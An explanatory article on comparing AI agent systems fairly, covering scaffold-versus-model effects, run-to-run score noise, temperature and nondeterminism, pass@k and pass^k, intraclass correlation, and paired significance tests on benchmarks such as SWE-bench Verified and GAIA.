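# Comparing AI agent systems fairly: noisy scores, held-out tasks and equal budgets

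## What a comparison of agent systems measures

An agent system is a language model (a program such as GPT-5 or Claude that produces text in response to text) together with the software, tools and limits under which it attempts tasks. The software, called a scaffold, framework or harness, builds the model's prompts, finds any tool requests in its output, runs the tools, adds the results to the next prompt, and stops when some condition is met. Researchers compare agent systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. They usually report the percentage of tasks each system solved and claim that one system is better than another because its percentage is a few points higher. That claim can mean several things, and the two percentages rarely support all of them.

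### One task from prompt to grade

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) shows a complete attempt at one task from the benchmark of the same name. The task includes a spreadsheet of menu-item sales at a local fast-food chain and asks for the chain's total food sales, excluding drinks, in dollars with two decimal places. A general instruction before the question tells the model to report its thoughts and finish with a short final answer in a set format. The agent system, GPT-4 with a code interpreter, first wrote a few lines of Python to load the spreadsheet. It then wrote code to add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda, and gave $89706.00 as its final answer. GAIA's scoring program evens out small differences of format and then compares the final answer with a stored one. In this attempt, the two matched.

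A tool call is one invocation of an external function, such as a search, a page fetch or a shell command. A step is one cycle in which the model produces an output and receives the result. The spreadsheet attempt had two steps before the answer, each with one tool call that ran code in the interpreter, though many scaffolds allow several tool calls in a step. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with every model output, tool call and tool result. A run is one attempt at a task or, when people speak of running a benchmark, one attempt at every task in it.

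A stage is one phase of a workflow, such as planning, execution or checking, and may contain many steps. Agentless and SWE-agent are both scaffolds for repairing code, but Agentless goes through a fixed series of stages (find the fault, write a patch, write tests), while SWE-agent loops until the model makes a submission. Because of this difference, *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had to count a "turn" as one call to the model in the looping scaffolds and as one whole stage in Agentless, so it did not compare the two counts.

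An attempt normally gets a grade of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. On a benchmark of n tasks with grades x₁ to xₙ, the success score is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, so on 500 tasks each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. The score estimates pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks.

Much of the evidence on comparing agents comes from two benchmarks. One of them, GAIA, has 466 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and each question has one short correct answer. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty, based on how many steps and tools their annotators needed, and withheld the answers to 300 of them for a leaderboard.

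SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a resolved issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent system gets the issue text and the code, then edits the code without ever seeing the tests that grade the edit. Some of these tests fail before a correct edit and pass after it, and others must pass both before and after. In one task, the issue reports that a function named kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the function returns the right expression. Anthropic describes a typical successful attempt at another task, in which the model looked through the files, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source, reran the script and submitted after 12 steps, though other attempts took more than 100.

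SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the strongest models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions, and every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. The benchmark's public archive of past attempts is still the largest source for studying how scaffolds differ.

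### Three questions that one difference may answer

A score on either benchmark measures the whole agent system, but readers attribute it to one part or another, depending on what they want to know.

| Question | What may differ | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Is scaffold A better than scaffold B for this model? | The scaffold, with its prompts, tools and control of the loop | Exact model version and settings, tasks, grading, limits on resources, machines |
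| Is product A better than product B? | Anything the developers ship, including the model | Tasks, grading, and the conditions a user would face, with cost reported |
| Did one design idea cause the gain? | That idea alone | Everything else, including the other prompts, the tools, the limits and the effort spent on tuning |

For the first question, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that run several scaffolds on one model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions and planned three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out. On the Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with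 ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. (These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's API. When those attempts were counted as failures, the gap was 14 points.) GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points on the same questions.

So which scaffold is better depends on the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found the same on web-browsing tasks, where Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct.

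A buyer choosing between products has less to hold fixed, because a better model is a legitimate reason for one product to win. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark: 45.9% under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Someone deciding whether to use Claude Code wants the second score, while someone comparing Claude with another model is probably better served by the first, provided the other model ran under the same scaffold. The buyer should also consider cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that two systems scored within two percentage points of each other on a web-navigation benchmark, although one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

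Researchers mostly want to answer the third question, which is by far the hardest. Starace's 28 points cannot be credited solely to dividing the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, because the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had no text editor, and it had a web browser that kept its state between actions where the others had web search. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the loop and the tools together, as Starace acknowledges. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. For Opus they barely differed, with advantages over ReAct of 1.20 and 1.29 on the log-odds scale in Starace's statistical model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the difference was larger, with plan-then-execute scoring 86.0% on Level 2 and the three roles 75.2%. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of one feature, such as the rater, because the two designs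 also differ in their prompts and number of roles. Isolating the rater's effect would require running the same scaffold with and without it.

### Why leaderboards seldom separate model from scaffold

Developers choose what to submit to a public leaderboard, and they submit the combination of scaffold and model they have built and tuned. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the table of scaffolds against models for SWE-bench Verified. Only 61 of 134 submissions had a single usable model label. Those 61 included 34 scaffolds and 30 models but covered only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations, or about 5%. Coverage is also sparse on other benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues studied nine and found only two on which anyone had run the same scaffold with four or more of the models on their list.

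The empty cells matter because of simple arithmetic. Write the score of scaffold A with model M as an overall average, plus an effect a(A) of the scaffold, an effect b(M) of the model, and a term c(A, M) for how well those two suit each other. If one team submits A with M and another submits B with N, the difference between their scores is

[a(A) − a(B)] + [b(M) − b(N)] + [c(A, M) − c(B, N)]

and a single number cannot be divided among three unknowns. Filling in the cell for B with M removes the middle bracket. The last one stays, and the submissions suggest that it is not small. Between Agentless and a scaffold from the software company EPAM, the gap shifts by 15.1 points when the model changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, enough to reverse which of the two is ahead.

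Liu and colleagues also looked at how much scores vary when the model stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores run from 168 to 317 tasks solved, a range of 29.8 points. By comparison, the thirty best entries on the whole leaderboard lie within 8.8 points of each other. The 29.8 points can't be credited to scaffolds alone, because the teams also differed in effort and in how closely they fitted the scaffold to the model, and they submitted at different dates. Still, the range is wide enough that a place on the leaderboard can't be treated as a property of the model. The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate "Bash Only" board for people who want to compare language models.

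### What 64,380 trajectories show about scaffolds

Running every scaffold with every model would be extremely expensive, so Ma and colleagues used existing attempts. They had 64,380 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, from 126 combinations of a model with one of 43 scaffolds. These covered only 74 of the 792 possible combinations of scaffold and model family, so they analyzed two subsets, one with the scaffold held constant and one with the model held constant. In the first, 33 models all run on a single scaffold, mini-swe-agent, so differences should come from the model. In the second, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each appear in eight scaffolds and GPT-4o appears in six. Differences between runs of the same model should come from the scaffold.

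Ma and colleagues studied how agents behave. They converted the logs into a common form, sorted every action into one of six kinds (exploring the code, modifying it, testing and so on), and measured features such as the share of each kind. With the model held constant, the choice of scaffold accounted for between 17% and 90% of the variation in the ranked values of these features. The median was 78% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences mostly remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same task by the same model, so they are not due to some scaffolds having had easier tasks. Among trajectories of similar overall shape, scaffolds produced more variation than models in 44 of 63 comparisons. The exception was long, exploratory trajectories, where the model mattered more.

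They then tested whether a given behaviour is associated with success everywhere, and often it is not. Attempts with fewer errors were more likely to solve the task in 47 combinations and less likely in 48. Shorter trajectories were associated with success in 111 of 119 combinations, but the strength of the association varied widely. The scaffold explained 64% of that variation, and the model family explained 10%. The 64% is inflated because there are 43 scaffolds to fit, and even randomly shuffled labels explain about 33% on average. It is still well above chance, but the equivalent figures for six of the thirteen features tested are not.

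This is good evidence that a scaffold changes what a model does, but weaker evidence on the three questions above. Ma and colleagues did not estimate how many points a scaffold adds to a score. They also treat each scaffold as a bundle of prompt, tools, limits and workflow, so they cannot tell which part causes an effect. The single-scaffold slice is also not fully uniform, because mini-swe-agent went through many versions while the 33 models were being added.

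### Rival explanations of a gain

If a team changes its scaffold but keeps the same model, and the score rises by a few points, the new design may be better. There are at least five other possible explanations to rule out first.

Chance is one factor in an agent system's score. A system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, particularly on GAIA, where live search results change between attempts (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2025). Chance has a larger effect when the sample is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 26.7 points, but this was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, with one attempt at each, which is too few to be decisive.

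The choice of tasks can also favour one system. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes two scaffolds that both scored 82.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 tasks of reproducing scientific results. Their results differed on 12 tasks, and since their totals were equal, each solved six that the other failed. If the benchmark had left out three of the six tasks that only the first scaffold solved, the second would have led by 8.3 points.

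Scores also reflect tuning. A developer who reads the failures on a set of tasks, adjusts the prompts and reruns the same tasks will usually see a higher score, but some of the gain will not carry over to new tasks. In the worst case, the scaffold already contains the answers. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all their results for one scaffold after finding that its built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark.

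A system may also score higher because it had a larger budget, meaning a higher limit on tool calls, steps, tokens, money or time. SWE-bench's main leaderboard lists systems that try each task several times next to systems that try once. A system that does more work does not always score higher, though. On GAIA's Level 2 questions, plan-then-execute beat ReAct with fewer tool calls. Starace counted an average of 6.4 per attempt for plan-then-execute and 22.0 for ReAct.

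Last, the infrastructure around the model can fail for one system but not the other. The interface fault in Starace's experiment mainly affected the two planning scaffolds and hid half of the gap for Opus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that some providers returned empty or cut-off responses from open models that other providers served properly. It also cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points between two programming interfaces.

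## Why the same agent scores differently from run to run

An agent system usually gets a different score each time it runs the same benchmark under the same conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of ten runs can differ by as much as 6 points, which is more than many of the gains researchers report. Anyone with repeated attempts at each task can calculate the size of this variation from how often the system solves each one.

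### From one token to a different trajectory

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring tokens. The software normally draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

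Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an invented customer-service agent with four possible next actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. If these actions have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and the temperature is 1, their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The agent therefore chooses an action other than the lookup in more than a third of its runs. At a temperature of 0.5 that share falls to 13%, and at 2 it rises to 55%.

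Although a different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, it can change an agent's tool call and so bring back a different file or customer record. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that result.

Tools can also return different results for the same call, because web pages change, databases update and requests time out. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the draws repeatable, but it doesn't stop a web page from changing. Scores can vary widely even without such changes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, resets the applications to an identical state before every run, but one task's score still ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs.

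### Why temperature zero does not make a run repeatable

At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which researchers call greedy decoding. The same prompt still often produces different text from run to run, because the token scores vary slightly.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each addition. With three digits, for instance, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in ordinary computer arithmetic: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

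A model computes its scores with very long sums. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the routines on the graphics processors split these sums differently depending on batch size. The scores for one request therefore depend on how busy the server is.

The changes are tiny, but they can alter which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Doing the arithmetic with 32 bits per number instead of 16 removed the variation.

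Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel threads on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. It attributes the changes to batch size instead, and its main experiment supports that view. The lab asked one model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

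This kind of repeatability slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab's test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. The later version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes even random draws repeatable. These options mostly help people who run a model on their own machines. Customers of a commercial service can't control how it batches their requests, and some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models.

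### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much all this changes a benchmark score. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training as a coding agent) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at zero. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

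The table shows the mean score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
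| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a second run of an unchanged system would score at least 2 points higher than the first about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent.

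Temperature zero did not reduce the noise. The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the individual increases could be chance. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

The researchers also found that two runs of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point of divergence was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32. Greedy decoding delays the split by only a few dozen tokens in attempts that run to thousands.

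In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were given the task of adding a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django, so that a program could loop over its pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first then searched a single file, and the second searched the whole directory. The first run found the right file but failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The second looked at more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

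This example shows how runs diverge, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. After the split, the two runs differ at thousands of points, any of which may have led to the misplaced method. Testing whether token 94 mattered would require restarting many attempts from each side of the split and comparing how often they succeed.

### Several attempts at one task: pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs make it possible to ask more than how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. With k = 1 both are equal to pass@1. If a task has m recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, the estimates for that task are

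pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a task and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the attempts. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.6³ = 21.6% for pass^3. This shortcut gives answers that are too high on average, because the observed rate is uncertain and cubing exaggerates overestimates more than underestimates.

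The ranking of two agents can depend on the measure. Suppose agent A solves the same 60% of tasks on every run and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 70% chance at every task. B leads by 70% to 60% on pass@1 and by 97% to 60% on pass@3, but A leads by 60% to 34% on pass^3. A programmer with a reliable test can let B try until the test passes, but a company whose agent issues refunds without anyone checking may be better off with A.

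Bjarnason and colleagues found large gaps between how many tasks an agent can solve at least once and how many it solves every time. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, run with the same scaffold at temperature zero, led it by 1 point on a single attempt and by more than 7 points with five attempts.

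### Predicting the noise from success rates

Suppose task i has a probability pᵢ of success on any one attempt, and the n tasks in a run succeed or fail independently of each other. The standard deviation of the run's score is then

σ_run = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the sum, and a task with even odds adds the most, 0.25. If all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had even odds, the standard deviation of the score would be 2.2 percentage points. If half had even odds and the rest had certain outcomes, it would be 1.6 points.

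In another coding benchmark, *AgentLens* (2026), half the test cases accounted for all the variation in passes and failures across five identical runs of one model. Of the 32 cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

The pass@5 and pass^5 figures from Bjarnason and colleagues are enough to check the formula. For a single task, pass@5 minus pass^5 is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − p⁵, which simplifies to 5q(1 − q), where q = p(1 − p). Since q is never more than 0.25, 1 − q lies between 0.75 and 1. The average of q over all tasks therefore lies between the gap between the two reported figures divided by 5 and the same gap divided by 3.75. The predicted standard deviation is the square root of that average divided by 500.

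| System (recommended temperature) | pass@5 − pass^5 | Average of p(1 − p) | Predicted σ_run | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 37.4 points | 0.075 to 0.100 | 1.2 to 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 27.1 points | 0.054 to 0.072 | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 1.1 points |

The predictions are consistent with the measured standard deviations, which are uncertain because each comes from only ten runs. For these two systems, treating each task as an independent toss of a weighted coin accounts for roughly all of the noise.

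The formula doesn't include trajectory length. Bjarnason and colleagues expect noise to grow as tasks get longer, because early differences have more time to build up, but the score becomes noisier only if the longer tasks have success rates closer to one half. A task so long that the agent always fails it adds no noise.

Scores sometimes vary more than the formula predicts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one system on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation at that mean would be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and it would only be that high if every task had the same success rate. The excess could be luck, but it seems more likely that something affected many tasks at once, perhaps a tool that failed for a whole run.

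LiveMCPBench also uses a language model as its grader, and that model writes new grading criteria in each run. Randomness in grading adds to the noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, the scores from three complete runs with GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Grading one fixed set of GPT-5.4's trajectories three times gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Three repeats are too few for precise estimates, but the grader is clearly not a negligible source of noise.

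Bjarnason and colleagues tested models that are fairly weak by current standards, which leaves open whether better ones are steadier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Their measure of consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², or 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it falls exactly as the noise in the formula rises. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models were more consistent on harder questions and others less, as expected if the noise depends on success rates rather than difficulty itself.

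### How a lower temperature can raise the variance between tasks

So far the tasks have been fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a larger pool of possible tasks, which adds a second source of variation. The variance of a score from one attempt per task is then

[ Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) ] / n

where Var(p) measures how much the success rate differs from task to task. Repeating the attempts K times divides the second term by K. It leaves the first term alone, and only more tasks can reduce that.

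Miller uses this to argue against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, its probability of answering correctly, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Var(p) is then 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if p was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The average of p(1 − p) falls to 0, but Var(p) rises to 1/4, so the total doesn't change.

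Setting the temperature to zero removes the benefit of repeating the test. With 500 questions and one attempt at each, the standard deviation of the score is 2.2 points at either temperature. Many repeats would bring it down towards 1.3 points at temperature 1, but at temperature zero it stays at 2.2 however often the model repeats the test. The temperature-zero score looks perfectly stable across repeats, yet it is a less precise estimate of performance on the larger pool of questions than an average over many repeats at temperature 1.

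Lowering the temperature can also shift the mean. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at zero. Both examples assume that greedy decoding is repeatable. It isn't for agents, so lowering the temperature may increase the variance between tasks and still leave much of the noise between attempts.

### Intraclass correlation

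Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the balance between these two sources next to the mean score. They use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers have long used to judge whether a measurement is repeatable:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance in success rate between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. An ICC of 1 means that the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. An ICC near 0 means that knowing which task the agent attempted barely helps predict whether it succeeded.

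When grades are 0 or 1, the two variances add up to roughly s(1 − s), where s is the mean score. We can therefore calculate the run-to-run standard deviation from the mean and the ICC as √( (1 − ICC) × s(1 − s) / n ). The last column below shows this standard deviation for two models with web search, which attempted each GAIA question 64 times.

| GAIA level | Model | Mean score | ICC | σ_run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
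| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3.8 points |
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.2 points |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.6 points |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.7 points |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 5.9 points |

The score from a single GPT-5 run over all 165 questions has a standard deviation of about 2 points. This includes variation from the time limit and the grading as well as the model's own randomness, because the researchers counted any attempt that took over 120 seconds as a failure and used a language model as the grader.

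The ICC is a ratio that can be low either because attempts at the same task vary a lot or because results hardly differ between tasks, so a higher ICC doesn't always mean a steadier score. On Level 3, GPT-5's ICC is twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues take as a sign of better consistency, but GPT-5's score varies more from run to run. GPT-4o failed almost every Level 3 question almost every time, so its results differed little between questions, which kept its ICC low.

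The researchers also tested eight systems on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-5 with search had the highest score, 77.3%, and the lowest ICC, 0.496. GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves, which would mean distrusting GPT-5's lead of nearly 14 points. That seems too strict, because after 64 attempts per question, chance variation between attempts accounts for only about half a point in each model's mean. The low ICC is a reason to distrust single runs, where GPT-5's score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

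Estimating the ICC reliably takes many attempts per question. For GPT-4o on Level 3 of GAIA, the estimate was 0.428 with two attempts per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. With few attempts, luck makes the questions look more different than they are, so the agent appears more consistent than it is. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

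## Testing whether a difference between two agents is real

Two agents that each attempt the same benchmark once will usually get different scores, even if neither is better. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between equally good agents. The estimate depends on whether the claim covers only the benchmark's tasks or similar tasks too, because chance affects both the attempts and the selection of tasks.

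### These tasks, or tasks like them

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of two models whose answers don't change when the test is repeated. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B gets 52 of the same 100. B is certainly better on those questions but may not be better on another 100 of the same kind, because the random choice of questions typically moves a score by about 5 questions. Wang accepts that B is better when only the fixed set matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how the models do on tasks outside the benchmark.

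Some claims also extend to other benchmarks. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a single agent and EvoAgent, a multi-agent workflow, three times each on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks. EvoAgent averaged 79.70% and the single agent 76.65%. The table gives the standard error of this gain for three claims, calculated from their published scores. A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have over many repetitions of the experiment.

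| EvoAgent is better on... | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| these 3,302 tasks | 3.05 points | about 0.2 |
| further tasks from the same ten benchmarks | 3.05 points | at most about 1.0 |
| other benchmarks, if these ten are a random sample | 1.2 points (mean of the ten gains) | 2.4 |

Chance rarely produces an estimate more than two standard errors from zero, so the data support the claims about these tasks and about further tasks from the same benchmarks. They don't support the claim about other benchmarks. EvoAgent gained 16 points on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, lost 12 on the mathematics contest AIME, and led on only five of the ten benchmarks. Fu and colleagues report the spread over their three runs and acknowledge that this spread leaves out variation between samples of tasks.

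Miller's split of the variance into a part from the tasks and a part from the answers also works for a difference. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that agents A and B solve task i. With one attempt by each agent at each of n tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is

[ Var(a − b) + average of a(1 − a) + average of b(1 − b) ] / n

Var(a − b) measures how much A's advantage over B varies from task to task. The uncertainty in a claim about tasks like these must include this term, because another sample might contain fewer tasks that suit A. For a claim about these tasks alone, only the two terms for chance in the attempts remain. As with a single score, repeating the attempts reduces only those two terms.

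Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent tasks can give the wrong standard error. Suppose one agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst who treats the 500 attempts as 500 independent tasks gets a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct figure is 3.4 points for a claim about tasks like these and 1.8 points for a claim about these 100 tasks alone. Miller's remedy for the wider claim is to average the attempts at each task, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

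### Unpaired and paired standard errors

If an agent scores s on n tasks with grades of 0 or 1, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For two agents that attempted separate random samples of tasks, the variances add, which gives the unpaired standard error of the difference:

SE_unpaired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

When two agents are tested on the same tasks, treating their scores as independent usually makes the standard error of the difference too large. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when we subtract them.

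A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task. That difference, d, is 1 if only A succeeded, −1 if only B succeeded, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. The gap between the two scores is the average of d, so its standard error is √(Var(d)/n). Since the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, we can also write this as

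SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two agents' grades across the tasks. With r = 0 this is the unpaired formula. With r = 0.5 and equal standard errors, it comes to 71% of the unpaired figure, which is exactly the standard error of one agent's score.

Wang found this last case to be typical. After comparing well over 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, including the public entries for SWE-bench Verified, Wang proposes the rule of thumb that SE(A − B) is about equal to SE(A). A simple model shows why. Suppose two similar agents have equal chances of success on any given task, and most of these chances are close to 0 or 1, following a distribution Wang found to fit the data well. Half the variance of one agent's score then comes from the tasks and half from chance in the attempts. In the difference between the two scores, the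 half from the tasks cancels and the half from chance counts twice, once for each agent, so the total equals the variance of a single score.

The rule fits badly when models score close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions. Two SWE-bench entries also departed from it because they shared an initial answer and differed only in a filter.

Pairing can't remove the chance in each agent's attempts, because A's luck on a task is independent of B's. Wang found that this chance usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the tasks do. In one experiment, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were tested on SWE-bench Verified repeatedly during training. An unpaired analysis showed nothing useful. A paired analysis put the difference 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. The standard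 error due to the tasks was only about a sixth of that due to chance. Two agents with very different scaffolds probably differ more in which tasks suit them, so repeating attempts should help less when comparing them.

### Counting the tasks that only one agent solved

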